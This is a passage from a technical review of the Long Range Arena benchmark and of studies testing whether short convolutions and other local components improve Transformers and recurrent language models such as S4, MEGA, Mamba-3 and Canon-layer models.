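A state-space model is a recurrent network with no nonlinear function between steps. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced the best-known early version, S4. Its hidden state x and output y follow

xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ

yₖ = C xₖ

where uₖ is the input at position k. Substituting the earlier states into the second formula gives

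yₖ = CB uₖ + CAB uₖ₋₁ + CA²B uₖ₋₂ + …

The same layer is therefore also a convolution whose kernel is as long as the sequence, and it gives the token j places back a weight of CAʲB. Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1. The preceding token then has a weight of 0.9, and the token ten places back has a weight of 0.35. With A = 0.999, a token 1,000 places back still has a weight of 0.37. S4 combines many such states and starts training with values of A chosen to give it a long memory. In an earlier model of the same kind, these starting values raised accuracy on pixel-by-pixel MNIST from 60% to 98%.

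MEGA keeps attention and adds a moving average over the sequence:

yₜ = α ⊙ xₜ + (1 − α ⊙ δ) ⊙ yₜ₋₁

Each coordinate has its own learned α and δ, both between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, the current token has a weight of 0.4, the preceding one 0.32 and the one before that 0.256. Like LocalRNN in the R-Transformer, the moving average mixes nearby tokens into each vector, so attention doesn't have to find them.

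The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained from scratch. The Transformer scores come from the original benchmark, and the S4 scores come from a later version of S4.

| Task | Transformer | S4 | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.4 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Text | 64.3 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Retrieval | 57.5 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Image | 42.4 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| Pathfinder | 71.4 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| Path-X | 50 (guessing) | 96.4 | 98.0 |
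| Average | 53.7 | 86.1 | 88.2 |

The Transformer learned very little on some of these tasks. In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) point out that a ListOps sequence starting with MIN usually equals 0 and one starting with MAX usually equals 9. A rule that uses only the outermost operation gets about 36% right, the same as the Transformer.

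On the Image task, the Transformer classified 69% of the training images correctly but only 42% of the test images. Two of the Transformer variants that Tay and colleagues tested exceeded 97% in training and still scored below 42% in testing. These two models had enough capacity to memorise the training images but did not generalise well to new ones.

Hiding the distant tokens didn't help. A Transformer with local attention averaged 46.1% on the five tasks other than Path-X, compared with 54.4% for one with global attention.

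### Pretraining on the task's own data

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, suspected that the benchmark's training rules exaggerated the differences between architectures. They trained each model in two stages, using only the task's own training set:

1. They hid some of the tokens in each input and trained the model to fill them in. They hid 50% of the tokens in images, 15% in text and 10% in ListOps. Models that read in one direction predicted the next token instead.
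2. They then trained the same model on the labels as usual.

The first stage adds no new data, but it gives the model far more to learn from. The Image task has about 45,000 training images, each with one of ten labels. A label provides at most 3.3 bits, so all the labels together provide at most about 150,000 bits. Hiding half the pixels gives the model 23 million pixel values to predict in one pass over the same images. A hidden pixel also tends to resemble the pixels around it, so this stage should teach the model to use neighbouring pixels.

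With models of the original size, the average rose from 53.7% to 81.3% after filling in hidden tokens and to 81.8% after predicting the next one. Amos and colleagues then used larger Transformers with RoPE and gave S4 the same treatment:

| Task | Transformer from scratch | Transformer pretrained | S4 from scratch | S4 pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 47.9 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Text | 79.1 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
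| Retrieval | 82.3 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.7 |
| Image | 75.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Pathfinder | 76.6 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| Path-X | 84.7 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Average | 74.3 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

Pretraining raised the Transformer's average by 12 points and S4's by less than 1, which brought the two level. The paper by Amos and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2024, and they repeated its conclusions in a summary for the 2025 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

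Pretraining accounts for only part of the recovery. The larger Transformer with RoPE averaged 74.3% when trained from scratch, which closed about 21 points of the original 32-point gap between the Transformer and S4. Size alone probably wasn't the reason. On Image, a Transformer with 10 million parameters reached 77.9% from scratch, while an S4 model with 100,000 parameters reached 81.4%.

Longer training doesn't explain the gains from pretraining either. Amos and colleagues fixed total training at 150 passes through the Image data and used a fifth of them for pretraining. With pretraining, the Transformer's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 84.5%, while S4's fell slightly, from 87.8% to 87.2%.

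Pretraining also made much of S4's careful design unnecessary. A simpler state-space model that started from random values averaged 55.0% on four of the tasks without pretraining and 80.5% with it. Amos and colleagues also inspected the convolution weights that S4 learned in pretraining. For Text, the weights were more concentrated on nearby bytes than S4's usual starting values. For Path-X, they peaked at multiples of 128 pixels, the distance to the pixels directly above and below. The model had evidently learned from the training data which offsets matter. This is direct evidence only about S4, since Amos and colleagues didn't analyse the Transformers' attention in the same way.

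Pretraining did not close the gap when models had to recognise spoken words, each given as 16,000 raw sound samples. Among models that read in one direction, pretraining raised the Transformer from 84.6% to 86.1% and S4 from 93.6% to 95.1%, so the gap stayed at 9 points. Among models that read both ways, it shrank from 9 points to 5. Raw sound may need more pretraining than Amos and colleagues used, or S4's bias may suit raw sound in a way that pretraining can't easily replace.

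### How much of the benchmark is local?

Miralles-González and colleagues tested how well a model performs when it can't use distant tokens. They trained stacks of four or six convolutional layers, where each layer reads only a fixed number of tokens on either side of each position. The model then averages the resulting vectors over the whole input to choose a label.

| Tokens read on each side, per layer | Text | Retrieval | Image | ListOps | Pathfinder |
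|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 46.6 | 45.2 | 51.8 |
| 5 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 64.5 | 50.6 | 51.6 |
| 15 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 79.8 | 52.9 | 51.2 |
| 30 | 85.4 | 89.0 | 83.6 | 52.7 | 72.3 |
| MEGA, for comparison | 90.4 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 63.1 | 96.0 |

On the two text tasks, very short stretches of text are enough. If each of four layers uses two bytes on each side, each final vector depends on at most 17 bytes, or about three English words. Averaging those vectors amounts to counting how many phrases sound positive or negative, and doing so scores within 1.5 points of MEGA. The original Transformer's 64% on Text therefore shows that it had trouble combining neighbouring letters, or at least learning to do so from 25,000 reviews.

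Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that most of the performance on the benchmark comes from short-range dependencies. Their results support this well for text and fairly well for images, but less well for Pathfinder, where the network did no better than guessing until each layer could read 30 pixels on each side. Even then, its score was only about halfway between guessing and MEGA's score. "Short-range" is also a loose term here, because six such layers together reach 180 pixels in each direction, which is more than five rows of the image.

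### Catching up without a pretraining stage

Miralles-González and colleagues also brought Transformers close to MEGA without a separate pretraining stage. They altered the training photographs, shuffled the numbers within ListOps operations (which doesn't change the answer) and added easier examples to Pathfinder, tripling its training set. For the text tasks, the model filled in hidden bytes while it learned the labels. With RoPE, it averaged 85.69% on the five tasks other than Path-X, compared with MEGA's published 86.25%.

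They then changed the position embedding and removed the extra training measures:

| Position embedding | Extra training measures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | Yes | 69.5 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | Yes | 80.3 |
| RoPE | Yes | 85.7 |
| RoPE | No | 65.0 |

Both changes matter, but neither is enough alone. Miralles-González and colleagues attribute RoPE's advantage partly to a built-in decay with distance, but Barbero and colleagues prove that RoPE has no such decay in general. RoPE more likely helps because it treats a given offset the same way at every position, which learned vectors do not. The model with learned vectors reached only 64.5% on Text, which has thousands of positions, compared with 88.5% for sinusoidal vectors.

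The same training measures also helped gMLP, a network that learns a separate weight for every offset in the sequence and doesn't require the weights to decay or vary smoothly. It averaged 85.98%, slightly more than S4 under the same conditions. Earlier researchers had found that long convolutions worked well on this benchmark when their weights decayed with distance and had few free parameters, but gMLP did well without either restriction once it had enough to learn from.

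### Adding locality and smoothness to attention

Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, took the opposite approach and built a bias into the Transformer. They presented the work at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*. Their attention has no new trainable parameters and makes two changes:

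1. It multiplies the score of a token r places back by exp(−αr). Each head has a fixed α, and one head has α = 0, so its scores don't decay.
2. After the softmax, it replaces each attention weight with the average of the weights around it.

With α = 0.1, a score of 8 becomes 7.2 one token back, 2.9 ten tokens back and 0.05 fifty tokens back. A score of −8 fifty tokens back also shrinks, to −0.05. The multiplication therefore makes distant tokens hard to tell apart, but unlike ALiBi's penalty, it doesn't push their weights towards zero. At the start of training, when scores are close to zero, it gives nearby tokens almost no advantage.

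Smoothing makes it harder to single out one neighbour. If a head gives the preceding token a weight of 0.9, averaging over three positions leaves it with a weight of roughly a third.

Zimerman and Wolf's model averaged 74.0% on the five tasks other than Path-X, up from the original Transformer's 54.4%. The largest relative gain was on Image, from 42.4% to 70.4%. But the original Transformer is a weak baseline. Amos and colleagues' Transformer with RoPE, trained from scratch without either change, averaged 72.2% on the same five tasks. The comparison is rough because their model attended in both directions and Zimerman and Wolf's in only one.

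Zimerman and Wolf also tested the two changes separately on four tasks, using attention restricted to blocks of 128 tokens to save compute:

| Changes to attention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ALiBi | 56.5 |
| Decaying scores | 63.2 |
| Smoothing | 66.0 |
| Smoothing and ALiBi | 59.9 |
| Smoothing and decaying scores | 68.5 |

Smoothing contributed more than the decay (Zimerman and Wolf swap the two contributions when they discuss this table). ALiBi, the only method here that favours nearby tokens from the start, did worst, and adding it to smoothing lowered the score by 6 points. Favouring recent tokens is evidently not enough to do well on these tasks. Averaging over groups of similar tokens, such as adjacent pixels, may be more useful.

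Zimerman and Wolf also quote a result missing from Wang and colleagues' comparison. On MNIST with the pixels shuffled, a standard Transformer scored 97.9%, while the TCN in Bai and colleagues' experiments scored 97.2%. With the pixels in order, the TCN scored higher, at 99.0% against 98.9%. Both differences are small and come from separate studies, but they fit the idea that the TCN's slight lead depended on local structure.

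### Missing bias as a shortage of training signal

Zimerman and Wolf argue that the original Transformer's main problem was poor generalisation rather than an inability to represent the tasks. They report that large Transformers can reach nearly 100% accuracy on their training examples, but a model can memorise labels without being able to represent the rule behind them. Amos and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found that the same architecture that failed when trained from scratch classified most new examples correctly after pretraining, so suitable weights must exist.

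In most cases, a missing bias acts like a shortage of data or training signal. A model with a suitable bias can learn the task from labels alone, while a standard Transformer needs more examples or more things to predict. Similarly, Amos and colleagues found that pretraining helped S4 more when they cut down the training set, with relative gains of up to 30%. Path-X is a partial exception. Amos and colleagues report that Transformers trained from scratch never exceeded 52% accuracy even on its training images, which suggests a difficulty in training rather than in generalising. They are probably referring to their smaller models, since the larger one reached 84.7% on the test images.

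The benchmark now barely separates good models. A pretrained Transformer averages 86.2%, S4 86.1% and MEGA 88.2%. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) reported 87.4% for S5, a successor to S4, in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*. When Miralles-González and colleagues retrained MEGA with their own set-up, its five-task average was 1.1 points below the published figure, and S4's score on ListOps was 3.6 points below. Differences of 1 or 2 points between architectures are therefore too small to interpret. Even the Transformer that reached 63% on ListOps was guessing whenever the outermost operation was a sum.

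High scores on the Long Range Arena also don't predict success with language. S4 was far ahead of Transformers on that benchmark, but its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 0.8 higher than theirs. In *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) review later state-space models and conclude that attention keeps an advantage when a task depends on retrieving exact details from the context.

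Large language models also train under very different conditions. They learn from a prediction at every token, so they don't have the shortage of training signal that comes with one label per input. They read mostly subwords, so they have much less need to assemble words from letters. Amos and colleagues tested one language model, Pythia, which had 70 million parameters and was pretrained on a large text collection. It averaged 71.6% on the five shorter tasks, compared with 62.8% for the same network with random starting weights. Pretraining even helped with photographs, raising accuracy from 52.6% to 67.4%. But Pythia had to adapt to single bytes and pixels, so its scores provide little evidence of how well it handles neighbouring words in ordinary text. These experiments also don't show whether local components still improve a language model after large-scale pretraining. Testing that requires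 training models with and without those components on the same text.

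## Does building in locality improve modern language models?

Since 2025, several research groups have pretrained otherwise identical language models with and without a small component that mixes neighbouring tokens. If attention handled neighbours well after billions of tokens of training, this component should help very little. A gain suggests that attention was missing some local structure or using too much of its capacity to capture it, as long as the gain doesn't come from extra parameters, extra computation or chance.

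### How a short convolution changes a token's vector

The usual component is a short convolution, with a shortcut that adds its output to the original vector. With a width of 3, the new vector is

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂

Suppose the vectors have two channels, with (2, 0) for "the", (0, 4) for "old" and (1, 1) for "can". Let w₀ be (0, 0), w₁ be (0.5, 0.5) and w₂ be (0.5, −0.25). At "can" in "the old can", the convolution computes

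channel 1: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

channel 2: 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2

The shortcut adds the original vector, so "can" becomes (2, 3). In "old the can", the same weights give 1 and −1, and "can" becomes (2, 0). Channel 1 gives both earlier positions the same weight, so it can't distinguish the two orders, but channel 2 can. Then, as with LocalRNN, no attention head has to find the preceding token.

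*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) uses a simple recall task to explain why a short convolution helps attention. A model reads a sequence in which A is followed by B, then meets A again and must answer B. The vector at the first A can't contain information about B, because the causal mask hides later tokens. Attention therefore normally needs two layers. The first copies A into the vector of its neighbour B, and the second attends to the position that contains the copied A and retrieves B from it. A convolution can do the copying instead, so one attention layer is enough. On sequences of 500 tokens, a one-layer Transformer with RoPE needed vectors of 128 coordinates to solve such a task. With a short convolution or a second layer, 16 were enough.

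The idea predates the current studies. According to Sieberling and colleagues, So and colleagues used an automated architecture search in 2021 to find Primer, a Transformer that applies short convolutions after the query, key and value projections and trained more efficiently.

### Canon layers on synthetic tasks

Allen-Zhu, who had earlier co-written the study of synthetic grammars, calls his version Canon layers, after the musical form in which several voices play the same melody one after another. Each layer is a convolution of width 4 with a shortcut. It can go in four places:

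- **A:** before attention
- **B:** on the queries, keys and values
- **C:** before the feed-forward network
- **D:** inside the feed-forward network

Using all four adds less than 0.45% to the parameters of a model the size of GPT-2 small. However, in a 1.3-billion-parameter model without special optimisation, all four slowed text generation by 21%, and A and C alone slowed it by 7%.

To test the layers, Allen-Zhu designed five tasks that a model must solve without writing out intermediate steps. The table shows the effect of adding Canon layers to Transformers with RoPE.

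| Task | What the model must do | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links | 2 to 4 times as many steps |
| Brevo | List everything an item depends on | About 30% more items |
| Capo | Memorise invented biographies | 10–15% more information per parameter |
| Mano | Do nested arithmetic with remainders | About 30% longer expressions |
| Lano | Generate strings from a many-level grammar | About twice the difficulty |

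In Depo, the model reads a loop of links in shuffled order, such as C→A, A→D, D→B, B→C. If asked for the item two steps after A, it should answer B. In the short-name version, a 12-layer model with RoPE got almost no four-step questions right on the largest loops, while the same model with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step ones right. In the long-name version, the plain model failed completely and the Canon model was almost perfect at 16 steps. Allen-Zhu sums up these gains as 200–400%, meaning two to four times the reasoning depth.

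The task combines local and distant structure. The two ends of a link are next to each other, but the next link may be anywhere in the context. A convolution can help only with the local part. When the names are long, it doesn't do even that alone, because one link takes 10 to 14 tokens and the filter covers four. Allen-Zhu suggests that the convolution builds better descriptions of short stretches of tokens, which attention then connects.

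Allen-Zhu explains the large gain in depth by the order in which models learn, starting with one-step questions and moving on to those with more steps. A model that learns the first steps sooner reaches longer questions before training ends, so a small local advantage can grow into a large difference in the final score. All models trained for the same number of training steps, and he notes that the plain Transformer might eventually reach similar accuracy. The results are therefore evidence that attention learns some local patterns slowly, not that it can't represent them.

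Having a filter matters more than which exact filter it is. Convolutions whose random weights stayed fixed during training also improved the results noticeably. Giving all channels the same weight at each offset sometimes made results worse, perhaps because the neighbours' vectors then blur into the current one.

Canon layers helped models without position embeddings (NoPE) the most. A NoPE Transformer scored almost zero on these tasks, but with Canon layers it matched RoPE with Canon layers and did slightly better on Depo. It did worse only on the grammar task, which depends on longer distances. The best design used RoPE on a quarter of the coordinates. On the hardest version of Brevo, the largest model got 28% right with full RoPE, 59% with full RoPE and Canon layers, and 84% with reduced RoPE and Canon layers.

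The improvement fits the theory, because a convolution gives the model access to the preceding token, which a single NoPE head can't pick out. It also suggests that much of what RoPE contributes on these tasks is information about the last few positions. Barbero and colleagues' experiments suggested the same, because the fastest quarter of the frequencies alone gave most of RoPE's benefit.

### Canon layers on ordinary text

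Allen-Zhu also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. At this scale, RoPE with Canon layers did about as well as RoPE alone. NoPE did badly by itself but matched RoPE once it had Canon layers.

He warns that most comparisons of this size mean little. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 points on one test of extracting facts from documents. All the models also did no better than guessing when told one person's birth year and that a second person was born in the same year, then asked when the second person was born. Because they fail at even two steps, comparing them can't show a gain in reasoning depth.

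So the benefit for NoPE is large enough to distinguish from noise, but any benefit for RoPE is not. Canon layers may help a standard Transformer only on tasks that ordinary text rarely involves, or their benefit may be too small to detect in benchmark scores at this scale.

A follow-up release, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2025), makes the comparison with far more training. It contains eight pairs of models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Each pair has a standard Llama model and a model with Canon layers, with the same settings. The Canon model did better in every pair. In one example, the gain was 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

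Eight wins out of eight would happen by chance once in 256 times if the pairs were independent. They aren't fully independent, because each setting appears twice with different learning rates. Counting only the four settings raises the probability to one in 16. The result is still the best evidence that a local component can help a Transformer even after training on trillions of tokens, when it has had ample data to learn about neighbouring tokens.

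### Seventeen places for one convolution

Tian, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Convolution for Large Language Models Technical Report*, tried a single convolution at 17 places in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model design with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each version from scratch on web text and measured perplexity on WikiText-103.

| Place | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No convolution | 13.42 |
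| Queries only | 13.38 |
| Keys only | 13.29 |
| Values only | 13.21 |
| Queries, keys and values together | 12.85 |
| On the shortcut around the feed-forward network | 13.02 |
| Before the query, key and value projections | 13.06 |
| On the shortcut around attention | 14.31 |

Adding a convolution improved both perplexity and training loss in 16 of the 17 places tested. Convolving the queries, keys and values together worked best, and a version with a width of 3 and a shortcut lowered perplexity further, to 12.79, for a total improvement of 0.048 nats per token. Tian and colleagues report that this adds less than 0.01% more parameters, but their totals, 1,720.57 and 1,721.03 million, differ by 0.03%. Both figures are too small for extra capacity to plausibly explain the gain.

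The ranking of places is less certain. Judging by the parameter counts, three entries in the report's tables use width-4 filters on the queries, keys and values, and their perplexities are 12.85, 13.05 and 13.13. These entries may differ in details such as the shortcut, but their spread is larger than the gap between the best and second-best places. The same uncertainty applies to the choice of width 3 and to the finding that adding a second convolution after the feed-forward network made results slightly worse. Allen-Zhu, by contrast, found that adding more convolutions helped. All 17 versions also share one baseline run, so a baseline that did badly by chance would make every place look better than it is.

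In independent work with a different kind of filter and a smaller model, Sieberling and colleagues also found that convolving all three projections worked best, and that the values benefited most when only one projection had a convolution. This makes sense because a convolution on the values lets a head that attends to "can" also retrieve some information about the word before it, and a convolution on the keys lets a head search for a short phrase instead of a single word.

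### A benchmark gain that rests on one test

Tian and colleagues then compared models with and without the convolution on seven benchmarks and reported a higher average with it in every setting. Much of the gain comes from one benchmark, WSC, which tests whether a model can tell if a pronoun refers to a particular noun. The last column averages the other six benchmarks.

| Model | Training tokens | Gain on all seven | Gain without WSC |
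|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 30 billion | +1.99 | +1.04 |
| 4B | 30 billion | +1.57 | −0.41 |
| 4B | 60 billion | +1.91 | +0.79 |
| 4B | 100 billion | +3.76 | +1.34 |

The WSC scores look unreliable. All are multiples of 1/104, so the test apparently has 104 questions, and chance alone would move a score by about 5 points. The largest gain, 18 points, arose because the plain 4B model fell from 54.81% with 60 billion tokens to 36.54% with 100 billion, well below the score expected from random guessing. The convolutional 4B model scored 63.46% at both 30 and 60 billion tokens. That score and the plain model's 36.54% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model answered yes to every question and the other answered no.

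Without WSC, three of the four differences are still positive, but they are about the size of the noise Allen-Zhu measured. The perplexity results are stronger evidence because perplexity reflects every small change in the probability of the right token, while a benchmark score reflects only whether each answer is right.

Tian and colleagues also compared the models' queries, keys and values on a single WSC question in which the same word occurs several times. These vectors differed more between occurrences in the convolutional model, as one would expect when the convolution mixes each occurrence with its neighbours. This confirms that the convolution does what its formula implies, but one example can't show that the effect improves predictions.

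### Filters that depend on the current token

A static convolution uses the same weights at every position, so it treats the last few words alike in "the old can opener" and "the old can swim". Sieberling and colleagues let the current token choose the weights:

yₜ = Σₖ wₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊙ xₜ₋ₖ

A small learned network computes the weights wₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ from the vector at position t. At "opener", the filter could combine the word with "can", while at "swim" it could weight "can" differently. The vector for "can" is the same in both phrases because the model computes it without using the words that follow.

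The first test used a recall task whose keys are one to three tokens long. A model might have to remember that abc goes with x and bc goes with z. After each key, a marker gives its length. To tell abc from bc, the model has to gather three tokens in one case and two in the other, and no static filter can do both. At a given width, one-layer Transformers with dynamic filters were more accurate than those with static filters or no filters.

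The researchers then trained language models on web text. The table gives perplexity on text held out from the same collection.

| Model | 300M parameters, 15B tokens | 2B parameters, 100B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.12 | 11.71 |
| Transformer with a wider feed-forward network | 18.99 | 11.67 |
| Static convolution on queries, keys and values | 18.66 | 11.50 |
| Dynamic convolution on queries, keys and values | 18.01 | 11.24 |
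| Dynamic convolution after every linear layer | 17.42 | 10.95 |

The wider network controls for model size. It has nearly as many parameters as the model with dynamic convolutions on the queries, keys and values, but achieves only about a tenth of that model's gain, so size explains little of the improvement.

Sieberling and colleagues fitted curves to models of 150 million to 2 billion parameters and estimated that a plain Transformer needs 1.33 times as much computation to match one with dynamic convolutions on the queries, keys and values, and 1.60 times as much to match one with convolutions after every linear layer. The convolutions also slow training more than their number of operations would suggest, because they spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory. Training speed fell by up to 8% for the smaller design and by 22% for the larger one at 2 billion parameters. This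 reduces the estimated advantages in actual training time to roughly 1.22 and 1.25 times, so most of the larger design's extra benefit disappears unless better software recovers the lost speed.

The gains on benchmarks were smaller and less regular. At 2 billion parameters, the average over eleven tasks rose from 58.35% to 58.94% with static filters and to 59.70% with the dynamic filters in the table. A lighter dynamic version, which shares weights between groups of channels, scored 58.46%, lower than the static filters. This contradicts Sieberling and colleagues' claim that both dynamic versions beat static ones at every size.

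### How much of the gain comes from neighbours?

A dynamic filter mixes in neighbouring tokens and lets each token rescale its own channels. Sieberling and colleagues varied the filter's width in their 300-million-parameter model. Although they don't discuss it, their results make it possible to separate the two effects.

| Width | Tokens that the filter reads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 19.12 |
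| 1 | Current token only | 18.42 |
| 2 | Current and preceding | 18.17 |
| 3 | Current and two preceding | 18.08 |
| 4 | Current and three preceding | 18.10 |
| 6 | Current and five preceding | 18.10 |

A filter of width 4 gains 0.055 nats, but a filter of width 1, which has no access to neighbouring tokens, already gains 0.037. About two thirds of the benefit therefore does not come from locality. Of the rest, the preceding token accounts for 0.014 nats and the one before it for 0.005, while tokens further back add nothing.

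Wang and colleagues' experiments with LocalRNN lacked such a control. The result also means that the compute advantages of 1.33 and 1.60 are larger than what a Transformer gains from locality.

A static filter shows more clearly how much neighbouring positions help. With a width of 1, it would only multiply each channel by a constant, which the projection just before it can already do, so nearly all of its gain should come from neighbours. In the 300-million-parameter model, that gain was 0.024 nats, close to the 0.018 nats that neighbours add to the dynamic filter.

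But even this gain may come partly from easier training. Many recent models use QK-norm, which normalises queries and keys to keep attention scores from growing too large. QK-norm alone lowered perplexity from 19.12 to 18.69, nearly as much as a static convolution, although it doesn't mix information between tokens. Adding a static convolution to QK-norm lowered the loss by only another 0.007 nats. If the two methods solved unrelated problems, their gains should have added up.

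Tian and colleagues' results conflict with this. Qwen3 uses QK-norm, yet adding a static convolution still lowered its training loss by 0.035 nats. Their model was larger and trained for longer, their filters had bias terms, and they compared single runs, so any of these differences might explain the conflict. Together, the experiments suggest that a static local filter lowers loss by roughly 0.01 to 0.04 nats per token. By comparison, using the preceding word lowered the loss of the simple counting models described at the start by about 2.5 bits, or 1.7 nats. A pretrained Transformer evidently learns to capture almost all of that benefit without a built-in filter.

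### Does the benefit shrink with more training?

If attention is merely slow to learn local patterns, building them in should help less as the training data grow. In Sieberling and colleagues' experiments, the gain from static convolutions fell from 0.024 nats at 300 million parameters to 0.018 at 2 billion. It was 0.012 in a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses 1 billion parameters per token. Across the same three models, the gain from dynamic filters fell from 0.060 to 0.041 and then 0.029.

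These figures don't isolate the effect of data, since the models also differ in size and design. A smaller gain in loss also doesn't imply a smaller saving in computation, because loss falls more and more slowly as models grow. The estimate of 1.33 can therefore hold across the whole range even as the difference in loss shrinks.

Tian and colleagues' 4B models show the opposite trend. Excluding WSC, their benchmark gain rose from −0.41 points after 30 billion training tokens to 1.34 after 100 billion. With one run per setting, the rise could easily be noise. The follow-up to the Canon paper shows that the benefit remains after 1 or 2 trillion tokens, but its gain on MMLU can't be compared directly with a difference in loss.

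### Recurrent models gain as well

Short convolutions were already standard in many recent recurrent models, including Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, which favour recent tokens by design. If short convolutions only made up for attention's lack of such a preference, these models should have little use for them. Sieberling and colleagues trained all three kinds of model with and without convolutions, at about 300 million parameters:

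| Model | No convolution | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.12 | 18.66 | 18.01 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.93 | 18.75 | 17.95 |
| Mamba-2 | 20.26 | 19.30 | 18.72 |

Adding static convolutions lowered Mamba-2's loss by 0.049 nats, twice the reduction for the Transformer, but lowered Gated DeltaNet's by only 0.010. Without convolutions, the Transformer did much better than Mamba-2, even though Mamba-2 has a recurrent network's bias toward recent tokens.

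Allen-Zhu also found that Mamba-2 depends on its convolution. When he removed it, Mamba-2's performance fell to that of gated linear attention, a simpler recurrent design. Adding Canon layers to gated linear attention made it match or beat Mamba-2. He argues that the convolution contributes more to Mamba-2's performance than the state-space mechanism does.

A recurrent model has a different difficulty with neighbouring tokens, because its state blends all past tokens. To retrieve the last token exactly, the model must separate it from the rest. A preference for recent tokens makes the last token prominent in the blend but doesn't isolate it. Short convolutions therefore seem to provide a direct copy of the last few tokens, kept apart by position, that takes little compute and that both attention and recurrence lack.

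### Why Mamba-3 does without short convolutions

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, removed the separate convolution from the Mamba design. They replaced it with a change to the recurrence, together with added bias terms. In simplified notation, the state h follows

hₜ = α hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) Δ α vₜ₋₁ + λ Δ vₜ

Here vₜ is token t's input to the state, Δ is a step size, α is the share of the old state that is kept, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The model computes Δ, α and λ from the current token. Mamba-2 corresponds to λ = 1, which removes the middle term. With any smaller λ, the preceding token's input enters the update directly as well as through the old state. The update is then a convolution of width 2 followed by a recurrence, so Mamba-3 retains part of the function of the separate convolution it dropped.

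Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules*, examined how trained models use it. In models with 187 million parameters, early heads with a very short memory put most of their weight on the preceding token. These heads are the recurrent counterpart of previous-token heads in a Transformer.

For example, in a head with constant Δ = 1 and α = 0.135, the tokens one and two places back get weights of 0.135 and 0.018 whatever λ is, while the current token gets a weight of λ. The preceding token therefore has the largest weight when λ = 0, but the current token has nearly four times that weight when λ = 0.5.

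Chang and colleagues tested how much this matters in four released models by setting λ to 0.5 in a single early layer. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell by 9 to 20 percentage points. But when Lahoti and colleagues fixed λ at 0.5 from the start of training, perplexity barely changed, at 15.76 instead of 15.72. Chang and colleagues found that this is because a model with a fixed λ learns another way to suppress the current token, by making the vectors used to write it into the state and read it out nearly perpendicular.

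So a recurrent model, like a Transformer, can learn to single out the preceding token without a built-in mechanism for doing so. The large drop in accuracy after the reset shows how much the released models rely on a small λ in that layer. But models trained with a fixed λ differ very little from those trained with a learned one, which shows that training can produce another way to single out the preceding token.

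### Local windows and distance penalties

Another way to build in locality is to restrict attention instead of adding a component. Rae and Razavi reported in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?* (2020) that a Transformer-XL predicted text better when its lower layers could attend only over a shorter range.

A window excludes distant tokens, so each nearby token starts with a larger share of the attention. But in a window of several hundred tokens, a head still has to distinguish the preceding token from all the others. Only very narrow windows remove that need, as with the single-position heads that improved Li and Cotterell's small models on WikiText-2.

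Allen-Zhu separately added ALiBi, Hard-ALiBi and Canon layers to a NoPE Transformer. ALiBi penalises distance gradually, while Hard-ALiBi lets the first head attend up to one token back, the second up to two, and so on. Both forms of ALiBi helped on the synthetic tasks, but Canon layers helped far more.

The difference may arise because some methods limit how well attention heads can search the context. A head with a narrow window can't search outside it, and a head with a distance penalty searches distant text less well. Adding a convolution doesn't restrict any head's search.

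### Looking up phrases in a table

Convolutions and attention both compute the meaning of a phrase afresh each time it occurs. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, store it instead. Their component, Engram, works in four steps:

1. It maps different spellings of the same word, such as those with and without a capital letter, to one identifier.
2. It takes the most recent tokens as a short phrase, or n-gram, and converts the phrase into row numbers in several large tables.
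3. It fetches the learned vector in each of those rows and joins them together.
4. It weighs the result against the model's current hidden vector, passes it through a light convolution and adds it to the model's computation.

The tables can't have a row for every possible phrase. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion pairs and 33 trillion triples. Engram therefore uses hashing, a fixed formula that assigns each phrase to a row, and some phrases have to share a row. It uses several tables with different formulas, so two phrases are unlikely to share a row in all of them.

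The fourth step matters because the lookup doesn't use the wider context. The pair "old can" always retrieves the same vectors, whether the sentence is about a tin or about what old people can do. Engram compares the retrieved vectors with the model's representation of the context so far, and can give them less weight when they don't fit.

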